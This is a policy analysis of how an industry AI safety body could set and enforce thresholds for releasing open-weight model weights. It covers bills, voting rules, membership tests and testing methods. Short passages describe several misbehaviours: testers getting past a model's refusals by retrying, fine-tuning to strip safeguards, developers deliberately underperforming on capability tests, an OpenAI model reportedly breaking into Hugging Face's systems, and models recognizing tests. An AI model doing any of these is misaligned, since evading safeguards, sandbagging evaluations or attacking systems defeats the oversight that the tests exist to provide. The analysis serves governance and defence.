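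Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a Chinese state radio report, cites American media as saying that the text lists no government enforcement or penalties for companies that break their commitments.

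The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The meetings give Meta and SAFA's three founders a common forum, where they could begin any negotiation over a release threshold that includes Meta.

### Bills that would regulate developers directly

Congress could also impose duties on developers directly, without a self-regulatory body. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, would do this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements, which increase with the size of the developer: model cards (published descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic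 risk. Uniform national standards would replace differing state rules. These duties would give the public and the government far more information about a model before its weights were released, but they include no power to stop the release.

Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

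Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed their own plans in June. OpenAI wants to build federal oversight around CAISI's expertise, Thomas reports, while Anthropic would decide which developers to cover based partly on their finances.

A power to block models, like the one in the Senate draft, could stop a weight release only if the government learned of the plan, tested the model and reached a decision before the developer uploaded the weights.

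None of these bills was close to becoming law in autumn 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

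### Who pays, who is left out and what the tests can measure

The most detailed criticism comes from three former officials and policy researchers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they say they think a body modeled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but they worry about who would pay for it. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

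The comparison with credit rating agencies fits some proposals better than others. An issuer that disliked its rating could go to another agency. A developer could likewise switch auditors under Google's plan, because developers would hire their own, but not under Thomas's, which would legally require it to belong to a single SRO.

Thomas also wants to collect the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its fees. But Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power, so the levy would separate the body from its members less than it seems to. Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, only neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the standards, and the companies' money would pay for shared testing equipment. This would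 separate them more cleanly, but somebody would have to find the neutral money every year.

The proposals also raise a security problem. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, whereas FINRA's examiners do not handle secrets that a foreign government would go to great lengths to steal. If the body held copies of the weights to test them, a single break-in could release several companies' models, which is the outcome a release agreement is meant to prevent. Hassabis would involve the national laboratories, and Google wants staff with security clearances. Both measures would help, but neither Hassabis nor Google has explained where the models would be kept.

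Another objection is that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. 李佳 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers with no part in setting the standards. Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That is convincing for audits and paperwork, but not for a rule against publishing weights, which would require no change from a closed developer and could end an open developer's strategy. Hassabis's offer of board seats for open-source representatives is a more relevant reply, but SAFA's founders have not announced anything similar.

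Competitors who jointly agree to withhold a product may be breaking antitrust law. Thomas proposes that Congress write an exemption. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that complied. A developer that left the voluntary body could then lose federal sales. SAFA as planned has no government sponsor to provide the exemption or the purchasing rule.

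Other critics doubt that the companies should police themselves. Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI, Stan reports, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues similarly in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, worries more about political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator that the White House controls. In June, the government restricted two companies' models and then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, which gives his argument some support. Independent auditors would avoid political control, but they could not stop a company that ignored their findings.

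The hardest objection to any of these bodies is about measurement. The Council on Foreign Relations piece points out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being useful once most models do well on them, and results often come without any statement of their uncertainty. A certificate also describes a model only on the day of the test, and the model may change afterwards. Hassabis would replace tests about every quarter and keep some of them secret. This should solve the problem of outdated benchmarks, but it cannot address changes to a published model, because outsiders will be making them.

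### Which proposals would bind a weight release

Only Thomas's SRO and the later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's body would clearly require a developer to pass a test before publishing weights, and both depend on a law that Congress has not passed. That law would also have to treat publishing weights as deployment. Hassabis refers to models "deployed in the US market", but a developer could post weights on a server abroad for Americans to download. Thomas partly covers this case by making American businesses responsible for deploying only open-weight models that have been cleared.

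Neither proposal sets a stricter standard for releasing a model's weights than for offering the model as a service, even though anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards. Testing every model without safeguards would identify those that are dangerous once the safeguards are removed, but it would also fail closed models that their developers could run safely. A self-regulatory body would therefore need separate standards for open-weight and closed models, which no proposal yet includes.

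Under the Senate draft, the government could stop a weight release if it acted before publication. A FARO could do so only after it had replaced developers' own frameworks with shared standards and gained the power to refuse a release. The FRONTIER Act's reported duties, the June testing window and the September accord would all leave the decision with the developer. SAFA would too, unless its founders give it powers they have not yet described and persuade Meta to accept them.

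## Who would be bound, and who could still release

Even if SAFA gained the power to refuse releases and persuaded Meta to accept it, other developers could publish comparable weights, and a single release would defeat the agreement. The securities and power industries recover from most violations, but published weights stay public, so a release agreement needs wider coverage than FINRA's or NERC's rules do. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

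### The arithmetic of a single release

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers each have a model above the release threshold, and each has a 10% chance of publishing its weights in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance of at least one release. If an agreement prevents seven of them from releasing, the chance of a release falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

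That is a large improvement for one year, but over five years the three unbound developers still have a 79% chance of producing at least one release. The agreement mostly delays the first release, raising the average wait from about 1.5 years to 3.7. The last developers to join also reduce the yearly chance of a release more than the first. Binding the first of the ten lowers it by about four percentage points, while binding the last lowers it by ten.

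A developer doesn't have to be reckless to release a harmful model. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a similar problem, the unilateralist's curse. Several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, and each will take it if he or she thinks it would do more good than harm. Everyone's estimate contains error, so the most optimistic person effectively decides. Suppose that publishing a model has a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think publication worthwhile 16% of the time. Among ten developers making independent errors, at least one would do so 82% of the time.

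Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by following a majority vote. A release agreement would turn that advice into a rule. But the advice is less convincing when most of the voters gain from blocking a release, as closed developers would if they voted on whether Meta could publish model weights.

The 65% figure also assumes that the ten developers decide independently and are equally likely to publish. The table shows how the yearly chance of at least one release changes under different assumptions.

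| Assumption | All ten free | Seven bound, three free |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, 10% each | 65% | 27% |
| All ten always decide alike, with a 10% chance of publishing | 10% | 10% |
| 20% each in half of all years, 0% in the others | 45% | 24% |
| The seven have a 2% chance each, the other three 40% each | 81% | 78% |

If developers' decisions to release weights are correlated, a release in any one year is less likely than if they decided independently, because those who would publish tend to do so in the same years. An agreement that binds only some developers is also less useful, because the others will often publish when the bound ones would have. Chinese developers' decisions may be correlated, since one government can change the rules for all of them. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and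 Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

The last row is probably closest to the real situation. SAFA's founders already keep their best weights closed, so binding them would remove very little risk. Their restraint could even make publishing more attractive to other developers. If it raised each outsider's chance of releasing weights from 10% to about 30%, three outsiders together would be as likely to produce a release as all ten developers were at the start.

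### The developers most likely to stay outside

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. When two US House committees opened an inquiry into Chinese models in April, they named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is another leading Chinese open-weight developer. At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo.

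Several studies measure how open-weight models compare with closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Other measurements cover hacking ability, which is closer to what a release threshold would cover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short tasks and simulated company networks, as its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of Moonshot's model on new networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an earlier Z.ai model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open and closed models using the research group Epoch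 AI's own cyber index.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days when its weights came out |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
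| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

By AISI's measurements, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones on hacking through most of 2025, and the lag has held roughly steady since July. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures compare only publicly available models, so they leave out any stronger models that closed developers had not released.

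Some of the outsiders have shown restraint. In August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further and removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. By Moonshot's own figures, the released version solved 81% of tasks in exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The released model is still far more dangerous than its predecessor, K3, which solved 33.3%.

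A body limited to SAFA's founders would also leave out some American companies. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Meta intends to keep publishing at least some of its models. In July Nvidia launched an alliance to build open AI security tools, with IBM, Hugging Face, Thinking Machines Lab and many others as founding partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Not all of these companies train frontier models, but they have little reason to let a body run by closed developers decide what anyone may publish.

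### American companies already depend on the outsiders

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the two House committees reported that their inquiry had found American companies of all sizes adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and the company. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that replacing one could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

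Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. They downloaded the weights and ran them themselves. Because the developers made no sales to these companies, an American body cannot use the threat of losing such sales to enforce rules against them.

The chairs also argue that the old assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds in critical areas", especially cybersecurity. As evidence, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than the assumed lead and is within AISI's range. It is more worrying that people can now download a model this capable and, by the chairs' estimate, strip out its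 safeguards with only a few thousand dollars of computing.

### What a few months are worth

If a closed model crosses the release threshold in June and a developer outside the agreement publishes the weights of an equally capable one in November, withholding the first model's weights delays open access to that capability by at most five months. That delay can be valuable for cybersecurity, because companies with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. AISI calls this preparation time, and defenders get some with each new generation of models, as long as open models lag behind closed ones. A few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because developing and stockpiling a treatment usually takes much longer than patching software.

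The agreement would account for only part of the delay. Closed developers would have withheld their weights anyway, and an open developer's restraint achieves little if a better model is already available. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on Raschka's index, and its weights had been public for 27 days when Amazon released Ergo. Withholding Ergo would have caused no delay unless it is better at some particular dangerous task.

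Withholding weights might also lengthen the gap, since outsiders could otherwise build on the best American ones. However, the House chairs report that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. Developers can copy abilities this way without access to the weights.

### Deciding who has to join

The proposals for an AI body would define its members in several ways, and a developer could evade each of them.

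**Training compute.** Thomas would start with anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. He notes that only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold, which measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do. The simplest way to avoid it is to stop training just below it, but a developer could also split the training into stages. Moonshot's Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run. A developer that spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the initial run and 4 × 10²⁵ on post-training would pass 10²⁶ in total, but neither stage would reach the threshold on its own.

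The rule could add together the computing used in each stage of training, but it would then have to cover cases in which someone else does the second stage on downloaded weights. A company that customizes a large open model for its help desk might count as "maintaining" one and get a vote on biological weapons, which nobody intends. Training on a stronger model's answers is harder to deal with, because it can transfer much of that model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

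**Company size or spending.** Anthropic's plan uses a combination of firm-wide financial tests, according to Thomas. Auditors can check accounts more easily than a model's abilities, and the tests would cover a large company before it finished its next model. But a company could avoid the tests by moving training into a subsidiary or renting computing cheaply from a partner. The House chairs say that Chinese developers receive state investment and subsidized computing, so their recorded spending may also understate their resources. The tests would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train, which would be the most likely to surprise everyone.

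Membership could depend on what a developer's models can do. Hassabis would use benchmark scores, and Google would eventually switch to a test of dangerous abilities. A capability test comes closest to the actual concern, but someone has to test a model to learn whether its developer should be a member, and a non-member has no duty to hand it over. Testers can also miss abilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them. A developer could exploit this by running the tests half-heartedly. It could also remove training material, as Moonshot did for better reasons, and take out just enough to score below the threshold, knowing that others could add it back.

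**Case-by-case designation.** Under Thomas's plan, the body's rules could also cover a newcomer plainly structured to avoid them. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Designation could catch most of the tricks above. But the agency would have to notice the developer, gather evidence and presumably hear its objections, and the developer could upload the weights in the meantime.

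A sensible rule would cover any developer that met at least one of the first three tests, count computing and spending across all its affiliates, and use designation only for exceptions. More small companies would then have to report to the body, which seems tolerable. The rule would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai, which can release weights from China regardless of the membership requirements in an American statute.

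### Duties on deployers and a registry

Thomas would not admit foreign developers as members. Their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and he doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Instead, he would regulate the American companies that make foreign models available, such as cloud hosts, resellers and businesses that use the models in their own products and services.

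The supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A business could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test.

Airbnb would have to check whether its version of Qwen was on the list, and DoorDash would have to check 25 families of models. Both have lawyers, assets and American offices, so they would take a penalty seriously. The harder part is knowing which models they are running, because, as the House chairs point out, someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026)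 reports that the chairs therefore recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists what a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

A registry might also influence foreign developers. They now lose little revenue if an American company stops using their free weights. That may change. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Moonshot or Alibaba earned money from American users, it would have a reason to build models that could pass.

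The registry would also hinder defenders. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and repelled the attack, SiliconANGLE reports. If the agency had not yet cleared GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving the attacker alone. An exception for emergencies seems necessary, though companies would be tempted to stretch it.

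### The person with a downloaded copy

These duties would do very little to stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House chairs. An American registry would not have deterred the attacker, who was already breaking more serious laws.

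The model's own safeguards would not have been much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Cost is also a weak barrier. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with similar closed models.

Regulators have a little leverage over very large models because many misusers would have to rent computing to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A law could require cloud companies to check their customers and look for signs of abuse. That might stop careless criminals, but it would not affect a government, or a gang with its own hardware or a cooperative hosting company abroad. Smaller models that need less memory also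 keep improving.

### Mutual recognition

Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can prevent the first upload. Under mutual recognition, each country would test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. Google proposed this in its June paper, and Thomas considers it the lasting solution. If China refused to let Moonshot publish a model above a shared threshold, that would protect people in every country, including from misusers whom rules for deployers can't reach.

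Each government would have to trust the other's tests, though, and neither would want to share the most revealing tests of hacking or biological ability. Countries would also need the same threshold for publishing weights. Otherwise developers could publish from the country with the loosest rules, and the other countries would have agreed in advance to accept the result. Little groundwork exists. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had 64 signatories but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, and it endorsed open-source AI without dealing separately with the most advanced models, as Özcan and colleagues note.

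China's position is unsettled. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Washington and Beijing were planning a dialogue on AI that summer, but Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw the dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing rather than easing, with both governments tightening control over frontier models.

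Beijing might restrict weight releases without any agreement. According to The Straits Times, the limits it discussed in July were meant to protect national security and keep control of Chinese technology. They were unrelated to an American release threshold. If those limits kept the strongest weights inside China, they would do more to prevent misuse elsewhere than an American registry could, as long as no copy leaked.

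## How the body would set a release threshold

Members must agree on how dangerous a model has to be before they withhold its weights. NERC puts each of its standards to an industry vote, whereas FINRA's board sets rules without a vote by member firms. Both procedures are slow compared with the pace of AI development, and whoever defines the voting groups can tilt the result of a vote.

### How NERC writes a standard

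Anyone can request a new standard. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), the request should set out the costs, the benefits for reliability and the technical case. A committee elected by the industry accepts the request, rejects it or sends it back for more work. NERC publishes accepted requests for 30 days of comment.

The committee then appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC's staff advise the team but have no vote on it. The committee may disband a team that makes no progress but may not tell the team to change the technical content. After a check that the draft is clear enough to enforce, NERC publishes it for at least 45 days. Companies sign up to vote during the first 30 days and vote in the last ten.

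Voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large electricity users and government bodies. The vote is valid only if at least 75% of those who signed up respond. NERC averages the share of yes votes across the segments, and the draft passes if the average is at least two-thirds. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a no vote without a written explanation. A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a vote for each of them, so a couple of companies cannot have the same weight as a full segment.

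In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters say yes and 116 say no. That is 75% in favour by a simple count, but the average across segments is 68.6%, barely enough to pass. Transmission owners cast 240 votes and generators cast 17, yet the two segments count equally. The draft would have failed if three generators had switched from yes to no, whereas it would have taken 38 transmission owners to have the same effect. Neither of the two segments for electricity users casts a yes or no vote in the example, so both drop out of the average. Those segments are chronically short of voters in real ballots too, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025).

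When a draft fails, the team revises it and tries again, with no limit on the number of rounds. A draft that passes goes to a final ballot, which the team can skip if support has reached 85% and the team plans no further changes. NERC's board then adopts or rejects the standard but cannot amend it. If the board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC, which must approve the standard before it binds anyone in the United States.

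### How FINRA writes a rule

FINRA's staff draft the rule, often after a suggestion from a member firm, an investor or the SEC. As FINRA describes the process, its economists assess the likely effects, and committees of small and large firms give their views before the draft goes to the board. The board can ask for public comments first, usually for one or two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC.

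The SEC publishes the proposal and generally allows 21 days for comments. FINRA usually responds to them and may amend the proposal, though a substantial change has to go back to its board. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC has 45 days from publication, or 90 with an extension, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it has up to 240 days from publication to decide. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

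A few rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists one from 23 November 2026 about limits on overnight price swings.

### What FERC and the SEC can change

FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. The SEC has more power because it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the organizations it supervises, although Thomas notes that it rarely edits them.

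Thomas also argues that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order, but this seems too strong, because Section 215 lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders. NERC has also taken unusual steps to comply with them. In 2024, industry voters failed to agree on standards that FERC had ordered for cold weather and for keeping solar farms and similar plants connected during disturbances. According to NERC, its board then completed both using a special power that it had held for more than a decade but never used.

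For a release threshold, the difference would matter most if the members wanted a weak rule. A supervising agency with FERC's powers could reject every lax draft, but developers could go on publishing weights in the meantime. An agency with the SEC's powers could set a stricter score itself, but it could also set a looser one to please a president who wanted more open models. Thomas would therefore require the agency to explain its edits and keep them within the body's assigned subjects, and would let courts review disputes.

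### Three years for a standard

Three standards that went to NERC's board in June 2026 give an idea of how long standard-setting takes. The dates and votes come from NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

| Subject | Starting point | Support in each ballot before the board papers came out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and similar generation | Project opened, May 2023 | 32%, then 91% |
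| Protecting substations from physical attack | FERC ordered a review, December 2022 | 12%, 47%, 57%, then 79% |
| Watching for intruders inside utilities' networks | FERC ordered changes, June 2025 | 84%, then 87% |

The network standard took less than a year because FERC had set a deadline and NERC only had to extend an existing standard to more equipment. The substation standard took three and a half years. FERC still had to review all three standards.

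FINRA can move faster. Two months of consultation and the SEC's full 240 days come to about ten months, plus time for drafting and revision. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones on hacking by roughly four to seven months. If a new closed model revealed a danger that no rule covered, an open model could pose the same danger before either procedure produced a rule.

NERC shortened some comment periods in 2023 to speed up its process, but this saved only a modest amount of time. A task force then spent a year on a larger overhaul, which NERC's board accepted in February 2026. Under the draft rules, companies would comment earlier and vote only at the end, to confirm that they agree. Staff hope to bring the new rules to the board in spring 2027, two years after the task force began. NERC is also exploring whether AI could write the first draft of a standard. FINRA's recent changes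 are more modest. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026) describes proposals such as shorter waits before retaking an exam, which would not shorten the SEC's review.

### A ballot for AI

Suppose an AI body adopts NERC's voting rule, with four equally weighted segments, and votes on a draft release threshold. The draft is supported by 50% of developers, 100% of evaluators, 20% of open-source groups and 80% of deployers, the companies that use models in their products. The average is 62.5%, below the two-thirds required, so the draft fails.

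Now suppose everyone votes as before but the segments are drawn differently. The table assumes that merged segments had equal numbers of voters and that both halves of a split segment vote alike.

| Segments | Calculation | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | (50 + 100 + 20 + 80) ÷ 4 | 62.5% | Fails |
| Developers merged with open-source groups | (35 + 100 + 80) ÷ 3 | 71.7% | Passes |
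| Evaluators merged with deployers | (50 + 90 + 20) ÷ 3 | 53.3% | Fails |
| Evaluators split into auditors and academics | (50 + 100 + 100 + 20 + 80) ÷ 5 | 70% | Passes |
| Open-source groups split into companies and volunteers | (50 + 100 + 20 + 20 + 80) ÷ 5 | 54% | Fails |

Each of these changes has a reasonable justification. Open-source groups do build models, and auditors do have different interests from academics. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore pick the change that produced it, without persuading any voters.

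Adding a new group has a similar effect. If insurers became a fifth segment, the draft would pass as long as at least 83.3% of them supported it. The body could limit this effect by giving newcomers less weight. FERC (2009) describes a Texas plan to add the state's grid operator to seven existing segments with a quarter of a vote, so approval would need 4.83 of 7.25 votes. If insurers had a quarter of a vote, even their unanimous support would raise the AI draft's total only to 64.7%.

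Merging segments also makes it easier for a single segment to block a draft. With four segments, a draft that one segment unanimously opposes can still pass if support in the other three averages 89%. With three segments, the other two would have to support it unanimously. A merger that allows one draft to pass could therefore cause a later one to fail.

Evaluators might not get a full vote anyway. If only four of them were qualified and willing to take part, NERC's rule for small segments would give them 0.4 of a vote together, and support for the original draft would fall to 56%.

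NERC's voters have complained that large utilities that own both power lines and power plants can vote in several segments. An AI company could do the same. Google, for example, develops models, uses them in its own products and sells computing power to other companies that run them. The task force considered letting each corporate family join only one segment. That would be a sensible rule for AI too, though it would not cover an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer. The task force also found that some people vote no because they have not read the draft.

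Capture could also produce a strict rule, because closed developers could use the ballot to stop a rival from publishing its weights. The supervising agency should therefore set the voting segments before anyone drafts a threshold, and approve any later change to them.

### Who sits on the board

NERC's trustees must be independent of the industry, so the industry's influence comes through the drafting teams and the ballot. FINRA has no ballot, so the make-up of its board matters more. It has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. If the industry governors vote together, they need only two of the public ones for a majority.

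Thomas wants a similar balance for AI, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. The body's members would elect the industry governors, because giving every company a seat would make the board too large. A new governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones, which should keep out both industry loyalists and people the industry would refuse to listen to. The agency could veto a choice. Terms would last more than four years, and only the board could remove its members, so that no president could replace them all at once.

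Hassabis wants the independent governors to be leading technical experts. Thomas thinks staff can supply most of the expertise and that governors need the temperament of an activist investor, someone used to doubting what managers tell them. To set a release threshold, the board probably needs some governors of each kind. A governor who cannot follow an argument about test design will have to trust whoever explains it, and many of the people best able to explain it work for developers.

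Elections have a drawback for this rule. If eight of twelve members kept their weights closed and members elected each board member by simple majority, closed developers could win every seat. Hassabis's plan for open-source representatives on the board would prevent that.

### What the threshold has to specify

A usable release threshold has to specify the hazard, the test, who runs it and the score that counts as too high. Every developer could claim to follow a vaguer rule, such as "Do not publish dangerous weights."

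Hacking is one example, and the numbers here are invented. The hazard is that someone with ordinary computer skills could use the model to break into a company's network. The test consists of 200 tasks on simulated networks, with fixed limits on time, tools and computing. Members must withhold the weights of any model that can solve at least 30% of such tasks. A laboratory that the developer neither owns nor chooses runs the test on the exact weights the developer wants to publish.

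Suppose the limit is 30% and a model solves 54 of the 200 tasks, or 27%. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 33%. If the rule looks only at the score, the developer can publish the weights. If the whole range has to be below 30%, the developer has to withhold them, and a model would need to solve no more than 48 tasks to pass. With 1,000 tasks, a score of 27% would pass this stricter rule, because the range would end just below 30%. The standard should state which rule applies before anyone knows a model's score.

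This calculation accounts only for chance in the laboratory's choice of tasks, not for the larger question of whether simulated networks resemble real ones.

In a release threshold, the test method matters as much as the score. NERC found that utilities were using inconsistent methods to decide which substations were critical, and that the existing standard allowed this. The new draft requires each utility to have a method with explicit criteria, but commenters disagreed over the word "Fault" because some electrical faults are more severe than others. The drafting team let utilities choose the type of fault and justify their choice. If a release threshold gave developers that much freedom, each could choose the kind of test on which its model looked safest.

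A single cut-off may also be too crude. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which the evidence of safety determines how openly a developer may share a model. For example, a model just above the hacking limit might go to vetted researchers under contract. This would preserve some of the benefits of openness, although each extra copy would add to the risk of theft.

### Testing what the weights could become

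Outsiders can strip a published model's safeguards, so a test of its weights has to cover what they could turn the model into. The testers should remove the trained refusals, train the model further on the dangerous subject and give it the tools an attacker would use, such as web search.

OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before it published their weights in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system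 to find a hidden piece of text.

The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI's study was a much more demanding test than checking whether the model refuses. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it chose the training, ran it and judged the results itself. The study also shows only what one team could do with the methods of 2025. Attackers can keep the weights and try again as methods improve, so a threshold needs a safety margin for techniques that don't exist yet.

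Later work has tried leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the initial training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted further training on as many as 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. They could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, so the test should include a search tool. In 2026, Moonshot did something similar with cyberattack material in the far larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also trained a version with that material, and that version's score is more relevant to a release threshold because it roughly indicates what an outsider might recover by adding the material back.

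The rule needs to set a budget for how much testers spend on training the model. If they spend $10,000, they may miss what a criminal group could achieve with $1 million. If they spend as much as the original developer did, they are more or less building a new model, and almost any weights would fail. The budget should depend on the hazard, since a government seeking a weapon can spend far more than a fraudster can.

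### Disputed results and models that recognize tests

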